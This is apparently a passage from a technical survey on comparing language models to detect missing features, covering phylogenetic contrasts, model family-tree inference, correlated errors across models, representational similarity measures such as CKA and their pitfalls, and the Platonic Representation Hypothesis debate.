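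Suppose a biologist measures brain and body size in eight species. If all eight split from one ancestor at the same time and then evolved separately, they provide eight independent observations. If they form four pairs of close relatives, the biologist has little more than four, because the species in each pair are alike mainly from having separated recently. In Felsenstein's worst case, 40 species fall into two groups of 20. Two traits are unrelated within each group, but the groups have different averages, and a straight line can always be drawn through two averages. An ordinary test therefore finds a significant relation, although the data are equivalent to closer to 3 independent points than 40. Choosing species at random does not help, because they still come from the same two groups.

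Felsenstein's solution was to analyse differences between relatives, called independent contrasts. The difference between two sister species arose after they split, so it is independent of the difference between two other sisters. The method assumes that traits drift at random, with a variance proportional to the length of each branch of the family tree. It repeats these steps until one species is left:

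1. Take two neighbouring species *i* and *j*, with trait values *X<sub>i</sub>* and *X<sub>j</sub>* and branch lengths *v<sub>i</sub>* and *v<sub>j</sub>*.
2. Divide the difference *X<sub>i</sub>* − *X<sub>j</sub>* by the square root of *v<sub>i</sub>* + *v<sub>j</sub>*. This is one contrast.
3. Replace the two species with their ancestor, whose estimated value is an average that gives more weight to the species with the shorter branch:

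$$X_k=\frac{X_i/v_i+X_j/v_j}{1/v_i+1/v_j}$$

4. Lengthen the ancestor's own branch by *v<sub>i</sub>v<sub>j</sub>*/(*v<sub>i</sub>* + *v<sub>j</sub>*), because its value is only an estimate.

In a hypothetical example, models A and B are fine-tuned from one base model, and C and D from another. A researcher wants to know whether the strength of a certain feature correlates with the share of requests a model refuses.

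| Model | Feature strength | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50% |
| B | 12 | 48% |
| C | 2 | 20% |
| D | 4 | 18% |

Treating the four models as independent observations gives a correlation of 0.95. Two unrelated traits would show a correlation this strong only about 5% of the time. We now give each fine-tuning branch a length of 1 and each pretraining branch a length of 3. The four models give three contrasts.

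| Contrast | Feature strength | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| C minus D | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| Average of A and B minus average of C and D | 3.02 | 11.34 |

The correlation between the contrasts is 0.73, which chance would produce about 27% of the time. Within each pair, the model with the stronger feature refuses less. The apparent relation comes entirely from one difference between two base models. Garland and Ives (2000), in *Using the Past to Predict the Present*, later showed that contrasts are equivalent to a form of generalized least squares, a regression method that allows for correlated data.

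Contrasts require a family tree with branch lengths and assume random drift, which describes fine-tuning poorly because developers push a model in a chosen direction. A cruder approach estimates how many independent observations a set of models is equivalent to. Avasthi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Phylogenies and biological foundation models*, do this for families of related proteins using Hill's diversity index, which ecologists use to measure biodiversity. One version of the index is 1 divided by the sum of the groups' squared shares. If seven of ten reference models descend from a Llama base, two from a Qwen base and one from a Gemma base, they count as 1/(0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), or about 1.9 independent models. Keeping only one from each family would raise the figure to 3. This calculation assumes that models within a family are identical and that families are independent, and neither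 is quite true.

Felsenstein allowed related species to count separately in one case, when a trait adapts to the current environment so quickly that ancestry no longer affects it. In models, the equivalent would be a feature that fine-tuning reliably creates or erases to suit its data. Two fine-tuned copies of one base model may therefore be independent evidence about a feature that arose in fine-tuning but not about one that arose in pretraining.

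### Family trees of language models

Developers do not always disclose what their models descend from, and two groups have used methods from genetics to infer it from the models' outputs. In Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri's *PhyloLM* (2024), each model plays the part of a population, an unfinished text plays the part of a gene, and the possible next tokens are the variants of that gene. The program gives each model the same 128 unfinished texts from collections of mathematics or code, and samples a continuation 32 times for each text. For two models that give continuation *a* to text *g* with probabilities *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub>, the similarity is:

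$$S=\frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_1(a|g)\,P_2(a|g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_1(a|g)^2\;\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_2(a|g)^2}}$$

The distance is −log *S*, a measure that the geneticist Masatoshi Nei devised for populations. Suppose there is one text with two possible continuations. If one model picks them 80% and 20% of the time and the other picks each half the time, *S* is 0.86 and the distance is 0.15. Texts that every model completes the same way, such as "May the force be with", are useless. When two models use different tokens, the program compares the first four characters of each continuation. A standard algorithm called neighbour joining then turns the distances into a tree.

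Yax and colleagues tested the method on five models from the Mistral family whose descent was public. It recovered the true tree with the mathematical texts, and with code it got the branches right but misplaced the root. They then applied it to 111 open and 45 closed models. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear clusters, but Falcon, OPT, Pythia and some GPT-3 models were mixed together. Yax and colleagues note that the OPT and Pythia models and the nearest Falcon model had all trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and suggest that the GPT-3 models had too. If so, the tree reflects similar training data as well as descent, and the distances alone cannot separate the two.

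Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compare whole answers. They gave 600 prompts from six standard datasets to 305 models and used another model to convert each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They joined each model's lists end to end and multiplied the result by a random matrix, which reduced it to 128 numbers while roughly preserving the distances between models.

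To test the method, Wu and colleagues took 83 pairs of models that the Hugging Face website lists as related and 83 random pairs that they treated as unrelated. They trained a classifier on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest, which came to only about 33 pairs. In the best version, a related pair scored higher than an unrelated one 99% of the time, compared with 79% for a classifier that used PhyloLM's distances. The method also suggested origins for models whose developers had not named the exact versions they started from. For example, it placed Vicuna-7b-v1.1 among the Llama base models and Orca-2-13b among the Llama chat models.

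Wu and colleagues attribute many of the classifier's false positives to gaps in Hugging Face's records. This is plausible for the many pairs of Qwen models on their list of examples, but the list also pairs a small coding model based on Qwen3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and a Falcon model with a Qwen one. These models may answer alike without sharing any weights. Similarly, a new generation of Llama can resemble the last because Meta reused data and methods. Both family-tree methods help identify close relatives, but a large distance on either tree does not show that two models are independent.

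### Errors that models from different families share

Language models often make the same mistakes, which suggests that models from different developers are not independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. On the other, which covered 349 models and usually had ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

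On the larger leaderboard, having the same developer raised the rate of shared errors by about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

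Even independent models can agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Good models will also be marked wrong together if the answer key is wrong and they choose the right answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, address the first problem by estimating from other models how often wrong answers to each question coincide. They also test whether some pairs of models are more independent than others. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compress together than separately, which indicates how much the responses have in common. To correct for length and character frequency, they repeated the measurement on scrambled text.

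Pairs of models whose responses were less alike also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions, though the average correlation was modest, at −0.22. This held after Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and for similarity of meaning. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. Researchers could use the same measure to choose reference models, although it has been tested on shared mistakes, not on missing features.

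These studies compare outputs, and models could reach the same wrong answer by different internal routes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked inside 15 open models from five families, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion weights. They trained linear probes to tell true claims from false ones using each model's final-layer activations, and counted how often the probes on two models both accepted the same false claim. If the probes accept false claims at rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate of shared errors is:

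$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two probes each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they would both accept the same 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this overlap rises to 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%.

With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, while the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' own answers, so examining activations did not make the models more independent.

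Training both probes on the same examples may have caused some of this correlation. When Gorbett and colleagues trained them on separate examples, the correlation fell by 0.04 for one type of probe and did not fall for the other. A shared error is also different from a missing feature. Two models may both accept a false claim because they lack the same knowledge, or because the claim sounds familiar. Even so, the results are evidence against assuming that a reference model is independent just because another company made it.

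### Gaps that all the models share

Comparing models can't reveal a gap, or a way of concealing something, that they all share. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gives a behavioural example of a shared gap. Of the more than 12,000 questions in a test called MMLU-Pro, all 37 models in the study answered 160 incorrectly, and in some cases they all chose the same wrong option. The test's answer key made these failures visible, but comparing the models only with one another would have shown nothing unusual about those questions.

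Biologists face the same limitation, but they can add a more distant species or, as with the hidden bird genes, use another sequencing method. With language models, it is harder to know which would be distant enough. Trott finds no clear principle for choosing a representative sample of them. If every developer filters the same kind of material out of its training data, adding another company's model will not reveal the resulting gap. Researchers would need information from outside the set of models, such as a test of an ability they had already thought of or a model trained on deliberately different data.

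### One feature found in two related models

Jiralerspong and Bricken found a pro-Chinese-government feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B when they compared it with a Llama model. They also found one in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B when they compared that model with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Although the two models come from different Chinese companies, the findings aren't fully independent, because DeepSeek made its model by fine-tuning the base version of Qwen3-8B.

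DeepSeek made its model by further training the Qwen3-8B base model on chains of thought, or written-out reasoning, from DeepSeek-R1-0528, according to the model card. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B is a fine-tuned version of the same base model, so the two models are siblings. But training on another model's outputs, a form of distillation, gives DeepSeek's model a second source of features, which a simple family tree cannot represent. Wu and colleagues nevertheless found that DeepSeek-distilled Qwen models lay near the Qwen3 cluster on their map, so the influence of the original weights remained strong.

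The simplest explanation for the two findings is that the feature arose once, when the base model learned it in pretraining, and both descendants inherited it. Alternatively, the base model may have lacked it, and each company's later training may have added it. The feature would then have arisen twice, though perhaps from a common cause, such as similar training text or the same government rules.

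The two comparisons also overlap in Felsenstein's sense, because the path through the family tree from Llama to Qwen3-8B and the path from GPT-OSS-20B to DeepSeek's model both include the pretraining of the Qwen base. A single event during that pretraining could produce both differences. The second finding shows that the method can detect such a feature in a sibling model and against a different reference model, but it adds little evidence that Chinese developers' models tend to acquire the feature independently. Researchers could test whether they do by looking for the feature in the Qwen3-8B base model and in a model that DeepSeek pretrained itself.

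## Similarity scores for whole representations

Researchers compared the insides of separately trained networks long before they could list the networks' features. They gave two models the same inputs, recorded the activations at one layer of each, and reduced the comparison to a single number. Computing this similarity score doesn't require matching individual features, so it can provide evidence for the first premise, that competent models share most of their features, without relying on the second. The score is much less useful for finding a gap, because two models can score almost perfectly even if one lacks a feature the other has.

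### What the scores compare and what they ignore

Let *X* be a table of the first model's activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and let *Y* be the same for the second model. Both tables must list the same inputs in the same order, but they may have different numbers of columns. Researchers usually centre each table before computing a score by subtracting each column's average from its entries. The order of the neurons is arbitrary, and changing it doesn't affect any of the scores below, nor does rotating the whole space.

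Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the first model's neurons and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then repeats the search, requiring each new pair of sums to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is the average of the correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to either model's activations doesn't change the score, even if the map shrinks a feature's direction to a millionth of its former strength. A variant called SVCCA first discards each model's weakest directions. Another, PWCCA, gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the activations.

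Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how similar each model makes every two inputs. The linear version is:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm, marked *F*, is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between every neuron of one model and every neuron of the other, and the denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. Doubling all the activations does not change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does.

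Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each model and correlates the two lists. With a rank correlation, only the order of the distances matters.

The Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible:

$$\min_{R}\ \lVert XR-Y\rVert_F^2\quad\text{where } R \text{ is a rotation or reflection}$$

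Researchers first scale both tables to a norm of 1, so the result runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 2.

Mutual nearest neighbours is the simplest score. For each input, the researcher lists the *k* inputs with the activations most similar to its own in each model, then computes the share that appears on both lists. If *k* is ten and the lists have four inputs in common, the score for that input is 0.4. The final score is the average over all inputs. It uses distances only to decide which inputs are neighbours.

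### Why a high score can hide a missing feature

Suppose a model's activations vary along 100 uncorrelated directions of equal strength, and a second model is identical except that it lacks one of them. If each direction has a variance of 1, the squared norm of *Y*ᵀ*X* is 99, and the norms in the denominator are √100 and √99. CKA is therefore 99/(√100 × √99), or √0.99, which is about 0.995. In general, if the variances are λ<sub>1</sub>, λ<sub>2</sub> and so on, losing direction *j* gives:

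$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{1-\frac{\lambda_j^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

Because the formula squares the variances, directions with low variance barely affect CKA. If the lost direction had a tenth of the others' variance, CKA would be about 0.99995. Rare features usually have low variance. A feature that is on in one input in a thousand has about 0.4% of the variance of an equally strong feature that is on half the time, and losing it would leave CKA at about 0.9999999. A test set of 1,000 inputs would also contain only about one example of the feature.

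The table also includes a case with the opposite problem, in which the two models share one direction, which has a hundred times the variance of any other, and their remaining 99 directions are unrelated.

| Case | CKA | Procrustes distance | Average CCA correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 equal directions lost | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.99 |
| The lost direction has a tenth of the others' variance | 0.99995 | 0.001 | 0.99 |
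| Only one very strong direction shared | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.01 |

CKA is almost as high for models that share only one of 100 directions as for models that share 99. The other two scores distinguish these cases, but none of the three can show which directions are missing. In the first row, every score would be the same whichever of the 100 directions was missing. A little noise spread over all the directions could also lower CKA to 0.995.

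In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) found the same weakness in a real network. They took the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model, and deleted its principal components (the uncorrelated directions along which activations vary), starting with the weakest. They used the distance between BERT models trained from different random seeds as a reference. They also trained a probe to classify sentences as positive or negative. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing.

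| Score | Components deleted before the change exceeded the yardstick | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The change in CKA stood out only after the layer had lost more than half of the information the probe could use. The change in PWCCA stood out earliest, but PWCCA had a different fault. It placed the seventh layers of two BERT models that differed only in their random seeds further from each other than either was from any other layer in its own model.

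Ding and colleagues then built benchmarks with 30,480 examples to test whether larger distances go with larger differences in what networks can do. Procrustes did consistently well, but on one set, about accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data, none of the scores did better than chance. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) notes that later papers, including one by Davari and colleagues, reported further pitfalls of CKA.

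### Similarity that comes from width and depth

Wide models can look alike even if they have nothing in common. Suppose we fill both tables with independent random numbers from a normal distribution, with *n* inputs and *d* neurons per model. CKA should be zero, but the usual estimate is about:

$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

For two models with unrelated, random activations, the CKA estimate is 0.80 with 4,096 neurons and 1,000 inputs. In a space with many more dimensions than points, random points are all nearly the same distance apart. Each model therefore represents every pair of inputs as about equally different, and this shared pattern raises the CKA score. With 100,000 inputs, the estimate would fall to about 0.04.

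Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers this false similarity. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA after a random shuffle of one model's inputs:

$$\frac{\sqrt{P_X P_Y}}{n-1}$$

*P* is the participation ratio, which measures how many directions a representation effectively uses. It is 100 if the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions, and close to 1 if nearly all of the variance lies in one. Two models that each have a participation ratio of 50 would have a chance score of 0.05 on 1,000 inputs. A corrected estimate, called debiased CKA, leaves out each input's comparison with itself and averages zero under shuffling. For mutual nearest neighbours, the chance score is *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs, regardless of how wide the models are.

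Model depth is a second source of false similarity. Researchers seldom know which layers correspond, so they often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 such pairs. If the pairs' chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but deeper models are still more likely to get a high score by chance.

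Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects with a procedure called null calibration:

1. Compute the score to be reported, such as the highest CKA over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model so that the rows no longer correspond, using the same shuffle for all its layers, and compute the same score again. Repeat this 200 times.
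3. Sort the 201 scores, including the real one, and take the 191st as the threshold *τ*. About 5% of scores would exceed it by chance.
4. If the real score *s* is above *τ*, the calibrated score is (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*). Otherwise it is zero.

With a threshold of 0.80, a raw CKA of 0.85 becomes a calibrated score of 0.25. Gröger and colleagues tested calibration on unrelated random data, and the scores stayed at zero for all the widths and depths they tried. When they calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the highest score, some of the inflation from depth remained.

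A calibrated score above zero makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the models may still agree for a trivial reason. For example, two language models that encode little more than the length of a text would also score above zero. The shuffling also assumes that inputs are interchangeable, so if several sentences come from the same document, researchers need to keep them together when shuffling.

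### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These corrections matter most in a dispute over whether AI models are growing more alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, tasks, and media are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this comparison, images and texts are shadows of the same world, and capable models recover that world from them. If a strong form of the hypothesis were true, the first premise would become safer as models improved, and an unmatched feature in a capable model would be more surprising.

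Huh and colleagues gave several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the possibilities. Larger models are also more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one.

They also analysed an idealised case in which images and texts each preserve all the information about the same events. Certain networks that learn which things occur together would then arrive at a representation in which the similarity of two things *a* and *b* equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

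$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Pointwise mutual information is zero for things that occur together as often as chance predicts, and log 2 for things that occur together twice that often. It depends only on the events, so networks trained on images and on texts would learn the same similarities if both preserved everything about those events. Real images and captions do not. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a picture can hardly express a belief in freedom of speech, and that language may not fully describe a solar eclipse.

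Their evidence came from two experiments. In the first, they compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs and found that models that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. In the second, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then computed mutual nearest neighbours with *k* = 10. For each pair of models, they reported the highest score over all pairs of layers. Language models that predicted text better had neighbours that agreed more with those of the vision models.

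The highest scores reached only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with major differences still to explain. They had first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They considered it too strict because it depends on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

### Shared neighbours without shared distances

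Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, both kinds of score rose with the language model's capability. Calibration reduced the correlation with capability from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85.

A version of CKA that depends mainly on distances between close inputs showed no alignment after calibration. The models' representations therefore matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how close those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues proposed the weaker claim that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They see it as a refinement of the stronger claim, since two representations with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbourhoods.

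CKA differs from nearest-neighbour scores both in using distances and in covering all pairs of inputs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that two models share. Because the tree spans the whole set, the paper treats it as a global counterpart to nearest neighbours. After calibration, agreement on links generally rose with model capability, as did agreement on neighbours.

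You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length. If *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub> are the lengths after scaling, the weight is:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{\lvert\log D_1-\log D_2\rvert}{\tau}\right)$$

This *τ* sets the strictness and is unrelated to the calibration threshold. Both the scores and the trend weakened at smaller, stricter values of *τ*. But at *τ* = 0.01, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to less than 0.0001, and even a 1% difference reduces it to 0.37. Separately trained models could share a good deal of geometry and still fail this test.

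The spanning tree also reflects less global structure than it appears to. Shi and colleagues point out that it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they examined, such links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. Agreement between trees is therefore mostly agreement on nearest neighbours. The remaining links showed no clear trend with model size.

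### Did calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues also questioned the calibration. The highest score may come from one pair of layers, while the threshold depends mainly on the pair with the highest chance score. For example, the best pair might have a CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.10 on its own, while another pair has a threshold of 0.45. Calibrating the best pair by itself would give 0.44, but calibrating the maximum across all pairs gives only 0.09. If larger models have layers that use more dimensions, the threshold can rise with size and cancel a real trend.

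They measured how CKA with vision models changed with model size across four language model families. In the table, 1 means CKA always rose with size, and −1 means it always fell.

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where CKA rose faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question.

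The evidence for and against convergence is fragile. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for statistical significance. The results also depended on how researchers prepared the activations. Huh and colleagues had cut off the most extreme values, because some neurons in language models produce far larger numbers than the rest. At the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, CKA and mutual nearest neighbours had trends of 0.70 and 0.84 with this step, but −1.00 and −0.92 when Shi and colleagues only scaled each activation to unit length.

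### Larger test sets and finer distinctions

The small number of inputs also weakens the neighbourhood evidence. With only 1,024 inputs, the ten nearest neighbours of a car might include vehicles of any kind, because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore searched for neighbours in much larger collections. The overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image-caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. In the larger collections, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

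Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so having more candidates does not fully explain the low overlap between vision and language models. That overlap also stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased *k* in proportion to the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%. They conclude that these models share coarse categories but organise the details differently.

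Shi and colleagues reply that increasing the collection while keeping *k* at 10 makes the score measure agreement at a finer scale. This explains at least part of the drop. But their own tests also found that the finer scale reveals differences between pairs of models that the smaller test missed. As the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the overlap fell steeply between vision and language models and more slowly between two vision models. It stayed almost flat between Pythia language models that differed only in their random seeds.

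Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend continued in newer language models. It did not continue on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Models that did better than those in the 2024 study were no more aligned with vision models than the upper end of the earlier trend would suggest, and their alignment seemed to level off. The trend partly continued on two older measures of language ability.

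Before this critique appeared, Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original hypothesis, argued in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that science aims to find universals, so the commonalities between models explain more than the differences do. Alexei Efros, a co-author of the critique, thinks the differences are more revealing. *Reality and Practice* raises a philosophical objection. It accepts that representations converge but argues that the mathematics concerns only relations between inputs and does not establish that models recover an independent reality.

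The dispute is mostly about comparisons between vision models and language models, but a search for missing features would usually compare language models with one another. The evidence of similarity is stronger among language models. Koepke and colleagues gave six of them detailed captions of images and used RSA to compare how the models ordered images of the same kind, such as different pictures of one breed of dog. The correlations were 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families. This supports the first premise for descriptions of ordinary objects. It is weaker evidence about features for deception, refusal or political loyalty, because such captions would rarely activate them.

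### Noise and sampling error

Two models can also have dissimilar representations because their training data were noisy. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied a case simple enough to solve exactly. Two small linear networks learn the same rule from separate sets of noisy examples. Let *S* be the strength of the rule relative to the noise, and *α* the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. The correlation between what the two networks learn is:

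$$\rho=\begin{cases}\dfrac{S}{S+1/(\alpha-1)} & \text{if } \alpha>1\\[2ex]\dfrac{\alpha S}{S+1/(1-\alpha)} & \text{if } \alpha<1\end{cases}$$

If the rule and the noise are equally strong (*S* = 1), the correlation is 0.17 with half as many examples as dimensions. It falls to 0.09 with 1.1 times as many examples as dimensions, then rises to 0.50 with twice as many and 0.80 with five times as many. The correlation is lowest where each network has just enough freedom to fit every example, including the noise. Each network then fits its own noise, so the two have little in common.

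Umar and Laio found the same pattern in nonlinear networks trained on real data. Networks that performed better on new data were not always more similar to one another, which casts some doubt on the idea that growing competence makes models converge. These networks are tiny compared with language models, and nobody knows how far the result applies to larger models. Still, it is a reason not to treat a low similarity score as evidence that one model lacks something, since both may have learned the same rule with different errors.

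A score is also only an estimate, because researchers can test a limited number of inputs. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance, so some systematic error always remains. This holds even for debiased CKA, which removes the chance score but divides one estimate by another. They recommend no single measure for every purpose, but they analyse one that does have an unbiased estimator. Centered Kernel Distance (CKD) uses the same ingredients as CKA but subtracts the two models' tables of similarities instead of dividing. With *M* inputs and *N*<sub>X</sub> and *N*<sub>Y</sub> neurons, the variance of the estimated squared distance is at most a constant multiplied by:

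$$\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{1}{M}+\frac{1}{N_X}+\frac{1}{N_Y}$$

The error shrinks as the number of inputs and neurons grows. The rate does not depend on how complex the inputs are, so comparing models on natural images doesn't require exponentially more data than comparing them on simple patterns. For two models with 4,096 neurons each, increasing the number of inputs from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces *ε* from about 0.0015 to 0.0006. Beyond 10,000 inputs, the number of neurons is the main limit. The theory treats neurons as a random sample from a larger population, which suits brain recordings better than language models, because researchers can record every neuron in a language model.

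More precise estimates would not make these scores better at finding gaps. Losing a direction changes the squared CKD in proportion to the square of that direction's variance, so losing a weak or rare feature would still barely change the score.

### Similar representations with different predictions

The fifth premise is that a feature's presence or absence matters for behaviour. Likewise, if similarity scores capture what matters for behaviour, models with similar representations should make similar predictions. Klabunde and colleagues tested this on image classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that cause a network to misclassify it. In 2022, Jones and colleagues had proposed that such robust networks all learn much the same representation, so studying one would be enough to understand the others. Their evidence relied heavily on CKA and a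 single image dataset, ImageNet.

Klabunde and colleagues used CKA, Procrustes, a version of mutual nearest neighbours and a measure based on topology. On ImageNet, more robust networks had more similar representations by all four measures, so the original result was not specific to CKA. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, only the nearest-neighbour score rose significantly with robustness. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation depends on both the trained model and the particular set of inputs, so similarity is never a property of the models alone.

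As robustness increased, the networks' predictions on ordinary images agreed less on average, even on ImageNet, where their representations became more alike. CKA and Procrustes gave slightly higher similarity for the images on which two networks disagreed than for those on which they agreed. Klabunde and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the last layer, which turns the representation into a choice of class. When they retrained only that layer, the networks' predictions became more similar. Two models can therefore hold much the same information but use it differently, and a similarity score for one layer's activations cannot detect that difference.

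### What the scores are good for

Similarity scores are still useful for deciding which layers to compare. To match features between two models with different numbers of layers, researchers first need to know roughly which layers correspond. CKA suits this task even though it is insensitive to small losses. In tests by Ding and colleagues, the seventh layer of one BERT model was closer by CKA to the seventh layer of another, trained from a different seed, than to the fourth or tenth layer of its own model. Procrustes could separate layers only when they were four or five apart. Researchers can compute debiased CKA for every pair of layers and pick the best match for each, as long as they don't treat the highest score as evidence that the models are alike.

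Researchers can also use the scores to spot a poor choice of reference model. If two models score barely above chance on the inputs of interest, many of their features will probably lack a match, and researchers will learn little from a missing match. They need to compute the scores on those inputs because two models might agree closely on encyclopedia articles and much less on requests for dangerous information.

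Mutual nearest neighbours also gives each input a score before averaging, so a researcher could sort the inputs by overlap and read those on which the models disagree most. If these were mostly requests that one model refuses and the other answers, that pattern would suggest where to look for a difference. It would not identify the feature responsible, or even establish that one model lacks a feature, since both models might have the same feature but one much more strongly.

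## Whether separately trained models learn the same features

Two models can have similar representations overall even if one lacks a feature the other has, so researchers have also compared models one feature at a time. These comparisons test universality, which can mean any of three claims:

- All competent models represent the same features.
- Each feature in one model has exactly one counterpart in another.
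- Features that correspond have the same effect on the models' outputs.

To infer that a model lacks something, researchers need to assume that all competent models represent the same features. They usually test this assumption by looking for one-to-one matches, so they can mistake a feature that one model splits in two for a missing feature. For example, one model might have a single direction for queens, while another combines a direction for royalty with a direction for women. Both models represent queens, but no single direction in the second matches the one in the first. Two models might also have matching directions for French text, though only one of them uses its direction to predict the next word.

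### Neurons that recur across networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained several image classifiers and compared them by matching single neurons with each other, one neuron with several, and groups with groups. According to a summary in *Agent Embeddings* (2018), edge detectors in the early layers reappeared reliably, but more meaningful features sometimes differed. *Agent Embeddings* applied the same approach to small networks that balance a pole. The networks that did this well had more similar representations than those that did it badly, even though the good ones often acted differently from one another.

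Olah and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, turned such observations into a general conjecture: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

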